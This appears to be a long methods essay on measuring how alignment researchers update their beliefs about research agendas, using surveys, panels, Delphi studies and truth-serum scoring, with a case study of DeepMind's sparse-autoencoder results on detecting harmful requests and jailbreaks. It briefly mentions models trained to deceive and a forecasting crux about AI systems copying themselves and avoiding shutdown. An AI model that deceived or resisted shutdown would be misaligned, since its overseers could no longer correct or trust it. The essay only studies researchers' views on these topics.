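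The formula is also accurate only if readers and non-readers would have changed their beliefs by the same amount without the paper. That is doubtful, because people choose what to read. Most readers of an interpretability paper will be interpretability researchers, who also hear more of the agenda's other news, see more of its failed experiments and worry more about its funding. Organisers can compare readers and non-readers who work on the same agenda, and can check whether the two groups' beliefs changed by similar amounts in earlier waves. Neither check rules out something else that affected only the readers in that quarter.

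Paying a random half of the panel to read the paper would deal with this problem. Suppose 80% of the paid half and 40% of the unpaid half read it, and average credence falls by 10 points in the paid half and 6 points in the unpaid half. The payment led an extra 40% of the paid half to read the paper and lowered that half's average credence by an extra 4 points, so reading it lowered the credence of those extra readers by about 4/0.4, or 10 points. But the 11-point limit now applies to the gap between the two halves, so reading would have to move people by about 27 points to be detectable. Organisers would do better to do this in the first days after publication. If only 10% of the unpaid half had read the paper by then, the limit would be about 15 points.

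People who haven't read a paper can still hear about its results. If a colleague tells them that the tools failed, their credence may drop too, and comparing them with readers will understate the paper's effect. Organisers should therefore ask not just whether each person read the paper, but whether they studied the experiments, read a summary, heard the conclusion from someone else or knew nothing about it.

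The team, its colleagues and people who comment on drafts can also learn a result before it is published. If the result lowered their confidence before the "before" wave, the survey would wrongly show that it had no effect on them. McDiarmid asked participants in the first phase whether they already knew the result of any replication. An alignment panel could ask the same about unpublished work.

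The remaining difficulty is that results come in clusters. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the results are independent once we know whether the agenda works. A researcher who gives an agenda a 40% chance of working and then sees three independent failures, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, should fall to about 8%. If all three teams used the same badly trained tools, the second and third failures may add almost no evidence, and she should fall only to about 25%.

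Researchers may not make this adjustment well. In *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* (2023), van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues showed psychology researchers sets of four experiments on one theory. The participants' belief in the theory rose with the number of statistically significant results, and a direct repetition influenced them more than a looser test of the same idea. An alignment researcher who mainly counts negative papers would overreact if the papers came from overlapping teams.

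### Google DeepMind's negative results in 2025

The sparse-autoencoder episode has most of these problems. In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale these feature-finding networks to larger models and to do more basic research on them.

Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues could not check directly whether the features matched them. Instead, they tested whether the features were useful for a task people already wanted to do, which was detecting harmful requests, including those hidden inside jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns in its training examples and so cope better with unfamiliar jailbreaks.

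It was compared with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property from all of the model's activity at one point inside it. The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and included jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector with a single feature could not fit the training set. One with about 20 features handled familiar kinds of request well but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes trained on the autoencoders' reconstruction of the model's activity also did worse on unfamiliar examples than probes trained on the original activity, so the autoencoders were apparently discarding information that the task required.

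The autoencoders' one success was helping the team notice accidental differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless examples, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets. The team then removed those differences, which may also have helped the linear probes, so the final comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

Smith and colleagues were unusually clear about how much the results changed their beliefs. They called the probing results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". Other projects had also found similar weaknesses, the features had known defects, and there were few convincing successes. Together, these made the team less excited about research on sparse autoencoders, and it guessed that the field had put too much effort into them. It turned to comparing different versions of a model, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting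 models that reason at length before they answer. It did not call sparse autoencoders useless, and said it might return to them if someone made progress on their main defects.

The post also distinguished an ambitious search for the model's true concepts from a pragmatic approach of accepting imperfect tools that do something useful. The team later adopted the pragmatic approach as a wider programme. Arb Research lists *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the autoencoder post, and colleagues, among Google DeepMind's outputs for 2025. If a panel survey had recorded a fall in researchers' credence at the end of 2025, its organisers would have had to decide whether the researchers were reacting to the experiments or to this later change of direction.

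### Replies from other researchers

Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the experiment did not really test sparse autoencoders. Even if these autoencoders divided a model's activity perfectly into human concepts, he said, a detector limited to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. He thought the negative result was nearly as likely if the method worked as if it didn't, so it gave him little reason to change his mind.

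He thought results of this kind should lower confidence in interpretability as a whole, because it is less needed if a simpler method works without any understanding of the model. He considered a linear probe used only as a classifier to be one such method. He saw defects in the features themselves as evidence against sparse autoencoders in particular.

Nanda replied that the whole body of evidence had changed his mind, and that his team disagreed about how much the probing result alone should count. He still saw the gap as a failure to find the right concepts, whether because harmful intent is not a true concept inside the model or because the autoencoders were poor. Marks later accepted that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model probably should revise their beliefs substantially. He had never shared that hope, so he had less reason to revise his own.

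Marks and Nanda could therefore read the same experiment and reasonably change their credences by different amounts. Survey analysts who expected every informed reader to update equally would mistake this difference for bias. Likelihood ratios recorded beforehand would have shown whether Marks began to doubt the test before or after its result. His comments don't show which, although he did say that the conceptual case for expecting the autoencoders to win had been fairly weak.

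Another commenter thought the comparison was unfair because the features contain less information than the activity they come from. He suggested testing whether the features could predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it was about to refuse a request. One contributor to the experiments wrote that he had lost confidence in interpretability more broadly, and had been doing less mechanistic interpretability since working on the early stages of the project. A survey taken just before publication would have recorded his views after much of this change had already happened.

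### Which results moved people

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which came out before the team's post, also tested detectors built on the method and found shortcomings. Simple alternatives gave similar results even where sparse autoencoders had at first looked promising, as in spotting accidental patterns in a dataset. The preprint is dated 23 February 2025, and Smith and colleagues cite it among their reasons.

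One paper describes the other as parallel work, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both. The two sets of experiments still provide more evidence than one would, since they used different tasks, but treating them as reports from unrelated teams would count some of the same people's judgement twice.

This earlier work had also begun to change readers' beliefs. A commenter on *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the post that accompanied the paper, called the findings a negative update because they made the method seem much less useful for practical tasks. The post itself, however, described pursuing a more ambitious version of the method as reasonable if someone had a promising direction.

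The same contributor who had lost confidence in interpretability also described that day's progress on cross-layer transcoders, a related method, as exciting. A panel surveyed in January and again in April would have recorded the combined effect of two sets of negative results, a prominent team's withdrawal and an advance in a rival method.

### What a panel would have needed to ask

To study this episode, organisers would have needed a wave in January 2025 with questions roughly like these:

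- What is the chance that, by the end of 2027, two independent teams will publish tests in which tools built on sparse autoencoders beat well-tuned simpler methods at detecting harmful or deceptive behaviour?
- How likely is it that a fair test on harmful requests will go against sparse autoencoders if that happens, and how likely if it doesn't?
- What would you answer to the first question if you learned only that Google DeepMind's team had stopped giving priority to the method?
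- What is the chance that linear probes will be in routine use for monitoring leading models by the same date?

The survey asks about linear probes because the experiment counted against sparse autoencoders but in favor of probes. If it asked only about "interpretability", and respondents counted probes as part of that, the two effects could cancel. The broad agenda would also be a poor comparison for sparse autoencoders, because Marks thought it was the agenda that the result affected most. Research on persuading governments to regulate AI would be a safer comparison, since a failed detector of harmful requests has almost no bearing on it.

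After publication, the organisers would repeat all the questions and ask when each person first heard the news, which of the papers they had studied, and whether they knew about the team's decision. The dates would help separate reactions to the February paper from reactions to the later post.

A researcher can take the team's decision to withdraw into account without deferring to it. The team had spent months with the method, and Nanda mentioned several failed attempts to use it, so the decision was evidence even for someone who had read every experiment in the post. Suppose a researcher at 40% says in January that the data would lower her estimate to 25% and that the decision alone would lower it to 32%. If she then learns only of the decision and says 20%, she has reacted far more strongly than she thought it deserved. If she reads the experiments and says 25%, the decision has probably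 added little.

With the team's cooperation, the organisers could run a cleaner test just before publication. They could send half the panel the experiments without the authors' names, and the other half the same experiments with the names and the announcement. Any difference beyond chance in how the two halves' beliefs changed would be due to the team's reputation and decision. With 50 people in each half, the same limit of about 11 points applies, and in a small field many people would guess who ran the experiments.

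*Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* describes an experiment that separated the effect of journal prestige from that of the data. Participants first rated their belief in a published finding at 73.6 on average. They then learned that someone had failed to replicate it. Belief fell by 20.9 points if the failed replication had appeared in the same journal as the original, and by 8.7 if it had appeared in a lower-ranked one. After participants read the methods and results of both studies, belief fell by a further 10.9 and 14.2 points, respectively. The difference between these two further drops could easily be chance.

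A journal's rank is a sensible clue to a study's quality before you read it, but it should matter much less afterwards. Yet the total falls were about 32 and 23 points, so most of the gap remained. If alignment researchers behave similarly, those who first hear that a famous team has left an agenda may stay more pessimistic than their colleagues even after both groups have read the same experiments. Organisers should record what people heard first as well as what they eventually read.

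### Crux questions and limited convergence

Two projects on AI risk have tested how much people change their views when they argue with those who disagree. In the summer of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and experts on various threats to humanity. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters at 0.38%. Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely by then, so they disagreed mainly about what it would do. Their views converged very little despite long discussion.

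The gap is less than three percentage points, but to reach 3% the superforecasters would have needed evidence about eight times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. Arguments are seldom that strong. Even if both groups updated perfectly on strong evidence, they could still disagree. If they accepted the same likelihood ratio, they would multiply their odds by the same number, and the experts' odds would remain about eight times the superforecasters'.

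The Forecasting Research Institute made a closer attempt at this in April and May 2023, when it recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Its report, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, describes a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and a concerned group of eleven domain experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had suggested the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

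| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they had done so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. If the organisers had not asked for reasons, they could have wrongly attributed these changes to the sceptics' arguments in the debate.

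The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. They differed on more general matters, such as how quickly the world usually changes and how far to trust an argument with many theoretical steps.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and years without one would reassure the concerned group. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%.

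Those numbers are small partly because they are in percentage points. In the institute's illustrative example, a question has a 20% chance of a "yes", and a sceptic who starts at 1% would go to 3.37% after a "yes" and 0.41% after a "no". The "yes" moves her by only 2.4 points, but it multiplies her odds by about 3.5. Multiplying the odds by the same factor would take someone from 40% to 70%. A panel on research agendas should therefore compare proportional changes in odds, or it will treat people with extreme views as stubborn when they have responded normally.

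Disagreements about agendas may be easier to resolve, if only because researchers' credences are probably less extreme. A sceptic at 30% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5.4 to reach an enthusiast's 70%, and two or three good experiments could supply that. But it would be difficult to find experiments that both sides accept as tests. In the adversarial collaboration, evidence that would have changed one group's views would often have had little effect on the other's. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power.

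Other scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration report similarly mixed results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of surveyed participants described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers classed as complicated. Some in the last group said the work had shown when each side's theory holds. Both sides might have learned this without changing their overall credence in either theory. An alignment survey could detect this kind of learning by asking how likely an agenda is to work under different conditions, such as with today's models and with models that actively hide their reasoning.

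One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thought participants were more likely to take a colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence than to copy it to fit in, but its data could not distinguish between these explanations.

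## Social influence on the views researchers state

A researcher who changes her mind because her colleagues did may have learned something from them, or she may want to fit in. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk could not distinguish between these explanations among its own participants. Organisers of research-agenda surveys face the same problem with every shift they record, but they can add questions and comparisons that help show which explanations are more likely.

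### Four reasons to follow colleagues

Colleagues often have evidence that a researcher lacks. Suppose a researcher has no time to read the forty papers on an agenda, but a colleague has read them and become less hopeful about it. If the researcher lowers her own credence in response, she is using that colleague's evidence. She would give the same lower number in a confidential survey, and she would rely on the colleague less once she had read the papers herself.

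In an information cascade, as Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), people sensibly ignore their own information because other people's choices outweigh it. Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to back an agenda that they initially think has a 50% chance of working. Each has run a private experiment that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and each sees the earlier choices but not the experiments behind them. Ana follows her experiment. Ben follows his, or tosses a coin if it conflicts with Ana's choice. If both back the agenda, Carla will too, even if her own experiment suggests it won't work, because she still gives it a 57% chance. The next person therefore learns nothing from her choice, and everyone after her also backs the agenda whatever their own experiments show.

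With these numbers, the group settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the time, however many people join. Someone who ignored her colleagues would be wrong 30% of the time, so it is reasonable for each researcher to defer. But this deference wastes most of what the group knows, because the majority would almost never be wrong if 100 researchers each reported what their own experiments showed.

The cascade depends on yes-or-no choices. If researchers state credences instead, Carla says 57% after a bad experiment and 88% after a good one, so the next person can infer her result. This is a good reason for a survey to ask for credences rather than agreement.

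Researchers may also care about looking well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed this motive in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). Forecasters shade their forecasts towards what everyone already expects if listeners take them at face value, but the forecasts become vague if listeners allow for the shading. In a contest that rewards only the winner, forecasters instead exaggerate their differences. Suppose 80 researchers all privately give a tool a 60% chance of passing a test. A researcher who joins the others in predicting a pass has a 60% chance of sharing the credit 80 ways. If she alone predicts a failure, she has a 40% chance of taking all of it. A survey would then record her as disagreeing with the others, even though she privately agrees with them. A panel that gave its accuracy prize only to the top few forecasters would create a similar incentive, even if it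 used a proper scoring rule.

Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) is about people who hide what they think because they fear disapproval. Suppose ten researchers privately doubt an agenda. One will say so once one other person has, another once two have, and so on up to a researcher who waits for ten. Nobody speaks, because each is waiting for someone else. Then a newcomer with nothing to lose admits her doubts, the least cautious of the ten joins her, and soon all of them have spoken. In a survey that names its respondents, stated support for the agenda would collapse within weeks, although nobody's private view had changed.

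| Reason for following | What a survey should show |
|---|---|
| Learning from informed colleagues | Named and confidential answers match; people follow colleagues who know the subject, and follow them less after reading the evidence |
| Information cascade | Wide agreement in yes-or-no answers, modest credences, and a quick reversal after a fairly minor public result |
| Reputation | Named answers sit closer to the consensus than confidential ones, or further from it where a bold call earns credit |
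| Concealment | Named answers lean towards the approved view; confidential ones lean less, and people overestimate how many colleagues hold it |

A researcher can have all four reasons at once. If researchers answered differently when named than when answering confidentially, that would show that learning and cascades are not the whole explanation, because a researcher who had been persuaded would give the same answer both ways.

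### The reflection problem

Even when researchers answer honestly, it can be hard to tell why their views change together. Members of a research team may all lower their credences because they copy one another or because they read the same paper. Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Similarly, someone who didn't know how mirrors work couldn't tell whether a person's movements cause her reflection's or the other way around.

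Suppose a paper directly lowers credences by d points on average, and each researcher also drops by b points for every point that the group's average drops. The total fall, m, then satisfies m = d + bm, so:

m = d / (1 − b)

The survey average would fall by the same 12 points if the paper had a direct effect of 12 points with no copying, 6 points with copying at b = 0.5, or 3 points with copying at b = 0.75. Teams also form among people who already agree, so members may respond alike because they interpret evidence the same way.

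To separate colleagues' influence from the effect of the evidence itself, organisers need news that reaches only some members of a team. Suppose they pick half the teams at random and pay two members of each to read a new paper with negative results for an agenda. The readers' confidence in the agenda falls by 10 points, their unpaid teammates' by 4, and that of people in the other teams by 1. About 3 points of the teammates' fall then came from their colleagues' reading, an effect too small for a panel of 100 to detect. The organisers would also have to ask whether the teammates heard the experiments described or only the conclusion, since hearing about the experiments is a way of learning the evidence.

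In a similar dispute over the 2026 Summit survey, a critic blamed prominent memos for the high score of AI-enabled seizures of power. An organiser accepted that recent reading had influenced some attendees, but thought many had considered the questions before the survey. The organiser also said that memos about the risks from AI systems that do what their operators want were among the most upvoted. Those votes fit both accounts, because attendees may have been persuaded by the memos or may have upvoted them because they already agreed.

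The critic also suspected that some attendees had answered as if they were dividing a fixed budget, so they had to lower one risk's score to raise another's. If so, a persuasive memo about seizures of power could lower the score for misaligned AI without making anyone less worried about it.

Comparing early and late respondents would help only partly, because people who answer promptly may differ from people who don't. It would be better to survey a random half of the attendees before releasing the memos and the other half afterwards. But with about 30 people in each half and a standard deviation of one point, the smallest detectable effect would be roughly 0.7 points, nearly as large as the average score of +0.78 that the critic wanted to explain.

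### What researchers think their colleagues think

In its 2024 survey, AE Studio asked alignment researchers about each topic twice, first for their own view and later for the view of "the alignment community as a whole". The researchers predicted the field's ranking of agendas well, from evaluations and interpretability at the top to theory at the bottom.

Respondents predicted their colleagues' views much less accurately on several other questions. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought the community did. They predicted that colleagues would see safety research and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, but respondents leaned fairly strongly toward seeing them as compatible. They were also more hopeful about significant progress on alignment before AGI than they expected one another to be.

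AE Studio likens these results to the false-consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their views. The answers on timelines look more like the opposite, pluralistic ignorance. A researcher who thinks AGI is more than five years away, but believes most of her colleagues disagree, may keep quiet about a view that most of them share.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers predicted what the whole community believed, but AE Studio could check this only against the people who answered its form. If the forum posts attracted an unusual group, the predictions may have been right about everyone else. The questions about the community also used an agreement scale, so someone who thinks 60% of researchers expect AGI within five years might give the same answer, "somewhat agree", as someone who thinks 90% do. AE Studio suggests asking people to predict the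 full distribution of answers next time.

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked 480 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, for their own opinions and for predictions of how the survey's respondents would answer. 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but the average prediction was 47%. The survey ran in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT, so the 17% is weak evidence of what such researchers believe now. The gap still shows that a technical community can misjudge its own opinion on a central question by 30 percentage points.

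In both surveys, researchers overestimated how many colleagues held the view associated with fast AI progress. This may be because people with that view write and speak more, or because large companies act on it. AE Studio found a similar gap between predicted and actual views among about 250 members of the wider effective altruism community. About a quarter agreed that causes concerned with the long-term future should be the movement's main focus, while respondents' predictions implied more than 40%. The predictions also matched where the money went more closely than the actual opinions did, so respondents may have inferred their peers' views from the decisions of a few large funders.

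The accurate predictions about agendas are good evidence against pluralistic ignorance on that subject, because people who misjudge their colleagues don't usually get the ranking right. They are much weaker evidence against conformity. Suppose 40% of researchers privately find interpretability promising, but 70% say they do because that is the respectable answer. If everyone has heard that answer many times and predicts 70%, the predictions will match the survey. Accurate predictions are just as likely if researchers adopted one another's opinions years ago and now sincerely hold them. One theme AE Studio drew from the written comments was that the community is "overly influenced by a few thought leaders", but a language model had summarised the comments, so it isn't clear how many people made the complaint.

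Repeating the paired questions would be more informative than asking them once, because it would show whether people's own views or their predictions moved first. In this invented example, credence in an agenda falls by about the same amount in two histories:

| Average answer (invented) | January | May | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own credence, after a negative paper | 50% | 38% | 37% |
| Prediction of colleagues' average | 50% | 46% | 38% |
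| Own credence, after a famous departure | 50% | 48% | 38% |
| Prediction of colleagues' average | 50% | 38% | 37% |

After the paper, researchers change their minds before they realise that their colleagues have too. After the departure, they expect their colleagues to lose confidence before they lose it themselves. The second pattern would suggest social influence, though the researchers might instead have noticed early that better-informed people were becoming doubtful. Organisers can score predictions about colleagues' views as soon as a survey wave closes, which they can't do for credences about the 2030s.

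### Showing experts one another's answers

In a Delphi study, organisers create social influence on purpose. They ask experts for anonymous answers, show them a summary of the group's answers, and let them revise their own. Anonymity is meant to let experts respond to one another's reasons without knowing who is senior or famous.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this kind, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk from AI rather than research agendas. The experts first answered in September 2025 and revised their answers in October and November. In the later rounds, they saw histograms of the group's ratings, anonymous comments and a summary of those comments. Their own earlier answers were already filled in.

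Some of the comments show experts responding to the feedback. One agreed with others' remarks about networks of interacting AI systems and raised education's rating from "minimally vulnerable" to "highly vulnerable", partly because schools have uneven technical skills and hold sensitive records. Another read the comments and still thought that organisations deploying AI were extremely vulnerable. A third, rating harm to AI systems themselves, kept a minority position and remarked that the other experts seemed uncomfortable with the topic. Saeri's team chose the published excerpts for clarity and for how well they represented common patterns, so the excerpts don't show how often experts changed their ratings.

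Saeri and colleagues have made their data public but do not appear to report how far the ratings moved between rounds, so their final results can't show whether the feedback brought the experts together. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic harm. They agreed more about who was most vulnerable. When the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings counted as consensus, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable".

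Part of that difference comes from how consensus was defined. The main test required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. (A supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) On a five-point scale, this test is easier to pass when the median is 5 than when it is 3, because a median of 5 means that about half the answers or more must be 5, while answers around a median of 3 can spread out on both sides.

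*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which includes a Delphi study of education experts, reports a smaller change. Between the study's second and third rounds, 12.2% of individual ratings changed, and two items that had lacked consensus reached it. The interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the answers, fell from 1.5 points to zero on "Diversity as Resource" and from 1.5 to 1 on "Connected Living". This is weak evidence of conformity, because the organisers had also added concrete examples to the items, which may have cleared up a misunderstanding. The experts had also agreed on 29 of the 48 items by the second round, so many of them had little reason to change their ratings.

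Dropout can also look like persuasion. In the AI study, 58 of the 272 experts did not finish all three rounds. If people with unusual opinions leave because they are tired of being outvoted, the spread of answers will narrow even though nobody has changed an answer. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) cites studies that lost more than 90% of their participants. It also warns that the pursuit of consensus can replace experts' conditions and caveats with a bland average. The paper promotes an alternative method, but its warning applies well to research agendas, because an expert may believe that a tool will work on today's models but fail on models that hide their reasoning.

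Feeding back respondents' numbers without their reasons can also lose evidence. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, give a mathematical example that is easily adapted to interpretability. Suppose a tool flags deceptive models, and it must be detecting exactly one of three equally likely things: deception, the formatting of the prompts or their topic. One researcher has ruled out formatting and another has ruled out topic, so each gives deception a 50% chance, while everyone else gives it 33%. Together, the two researchers' findings prove that the tool detects deception, but respondents who see only the probabilities can't tell.

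The organisers publish the numbers and ask again. If the researchers assume that the two people who said 50% had ruled out different things, they will correctly conclude that the probability is 100%. If they assume that both had run the same test, they will stay at 50%. If they consider every degree of overlap equally likely, they will settle on the natural logarithm of 2, or about 69%. The consensus depends on what the researchers guess about one another's evidence, and an outsider who saw only the 69% would not know that a proof existed. If each researcher had added a sentence about what she had ruled out, the group would have reached the correct answer.

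To measure the effect of feedback in an alignment panel, organisers could show the group's answers to a random half of respondents, then ask everyone to answer again. The half who don't see them are needed for comparison because extreme answers move towards the average even without feedback. Under the earlier assumptions about reporting error, people in that half who first said 80% would average 74% the second time. If people who also said 80% but then saw a group average of 50% averaged 66%, the feedback would account for 8 of the 14 points by which their answers fell. To find out whose opinions influence respondents more, organisers could, without deceiving anyone, show one half the true average for company researchers and the other half the true average for academics.

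### Ways of getting franker answers

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s support letting people answer surveys privately. Participants had to match the length of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers privately. Judging a research agenda is far harder than judging the length of a line, so alignment researchers may have better reasons to follow the group.

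A panel can't be completely anonymous, because organisers have to link each person's answers over time. It can be confidential, which means that someone could identify the respondents but promises not to. To test whether this promise is enough for people to answer candidly, organisers could randomly tell half the panel that their answers will be published under their names and the other half that they won't, and then keep both promises. With 50 people in each half and a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so a gap would need to be about 14 points to be detectable. Researchers in the named half may also decline to answer, and those with the most to hide are the most likely to decline.

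A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without asking anyone about it directly. Half the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, without saying which. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "My employer's main safety agenda will probably fail." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% of respondents agree with the sensitive one.

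The method protects respondents well but needs far too large a sample. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the 30% estimate from a panel of 100 has a standard error of 20 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly 70%. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 1,600 respondents, more than twice the roughly 600 staff at technical safety organisations. The method also estimates only the share of the group that holds a view, so organisers couldn't see which researchers had changed their minds.

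Surveys should by default collect people's answers before showing them anyone else's, which is easy to do. This prevents the survey from adding social influence of its own, but it can't remove the influence of a year of conversations and forum posts.

Survey organisers can record whose views influence each researcher. They could ask her to name up to three people whose change of mind about an agenda would most affect her own view, and to estimate how far she would move if one of them lowered their probability that the agenda will work from 60% to 30%. If she predicts a drop of 5 percentage points but drops by 20 when that person does lose confidence, she followed them more than she thought was warranted, or she learned of further evidence at the same time. The names would also show how many independent opinions a panel contains. If 60 of 80 researchers rely on the same two people, a large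 majority may reflect little more than those two people's readings of the evidence.

A list of the people respondents defer to would in effect rank influence in a field where people review one another's grants. Organisers could leave the names with the person who holds the identity codes and publish only how much of the deference goes to a few people. They should also collect the names before any big announcement, since respondents may later wrongly remember having trusted whoever turned out to be right.

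### How the Bayesian truth serum works

Drazen Prelec proposed a way to pay for honesty when nobody can check the answers, in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). It needs the same two questions as AE Studio's paired design, which are what a respondent thinks and how many others she expects to agree. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(share who gave it / share predicted)

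The predicted share is a geometric mean of everyone's predictions. Suppose 30% of researchers endorse the statement that interpretability will fail on the models that matter most, and the predicted share was 20%. Everyone who endorsed it scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and everyone who rejected it scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. The endorsers score higher even though they are outnumbered more than two to one, so an answer doesn't have to be popular to score well.

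A separate score rewards accurate predictions. Its maximum is zero, which a researcher gets by predicting exactly 30%. She scores about −0.03 if she predicts 20% and about −0.08 if she predicts 50%.

The method works because a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. Suppose everyone knows that the share of researchers who doubt interpretability is either 40% or 10%, and thinks the two equally likely before considering her own view. A researcher who has doubts takes them as evidence for the higher share, so she gives it an 80% chance and expects 34% of colleagues to agree with her. Someone without doubts expects only 22% to be doubters. The doubter therefore thinks that other people underestimate how common doubt is, so if everyone else is honest, she expects to score better by admitting her doubts (about 0.17) than by hiding them (about −0.12). A researcher without doubts expects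 about 0.02 for saying so and −0.33 for pretending to have some.

These calculations require respondents to start with the same beliefs about the field, to treat their own opinion as evidence in the same way, and to expect everyone else to answer honestly. Prelec's original proof also assumes a very large number of respondents. An alignment panel would have perhaps a hundred, many of whom disagree about what the field is like. A group of friends could raise a statement's score by agreeing to endorse it and to predict that few people would.

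A $50 bonus also won't persuade someone who thinks she could lose a job by being honest, and somebody has to know which answers she gave in order to pay her. Osipov and Osipov consider the serum effective in most settings but poorly suited to pooling different kinds of evidence on a hard scientific question. The two researchers in their example earn the reward by honestly saying 50%, without having to tell anyone what they ruled out.

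### Why anonymity is hard to promise

Removing names does little to hide who respondents are in a field where people know one another. AE Studio published the anonymised answers of about 125 alignment researchers. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, and 18% of respondents led or helped to lead an organisation. If women were as likely as men to be leaders, about two respondents were women in such roles. Only four respondents called themselves conservative, so anyone who knew that a certain conservative researcher had taken part could narrow the search to at most four records. The survey also included personality tests.

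In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues protected their experts differently, by reporting answers only in aggregate and removing identifiers from quotations. However, many of the experts are named as co-authors, mostly with their employers listed, and only nine respondents said they worked at a frontier AI company. Credit is a fair reward for answering three rounds of questions, but it gives readers a list of names to match against the comments, and distinctive phrasing or a favourite example could be enough to identify someone.

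Respondents' anonymity is harder to protect in a panel than in a single survey because each wave adds to a person's record. A researcher who has published three of her credences on a blog may be the only panelist with that combination, and anyone who matches them to her record can read her other answers. Organisers can reduce this risk by letting outside analysts run calculations without downloading individual records.

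Averages can also reveal an individual's answer. Suppose 11 people at one company average 50% in January. One leaves the panel, the other ten give the same answers in April, and the published average rises to 53%. The January answers added up to 550 and the April answers add up to 530, so the person who left must have said 20%. A rule against publishing averages for fewer than ten people would not have prevented this. The organisers could round the averages or publish them only once a year, but then readers might miss a change that followed a particular result by a few weeks.
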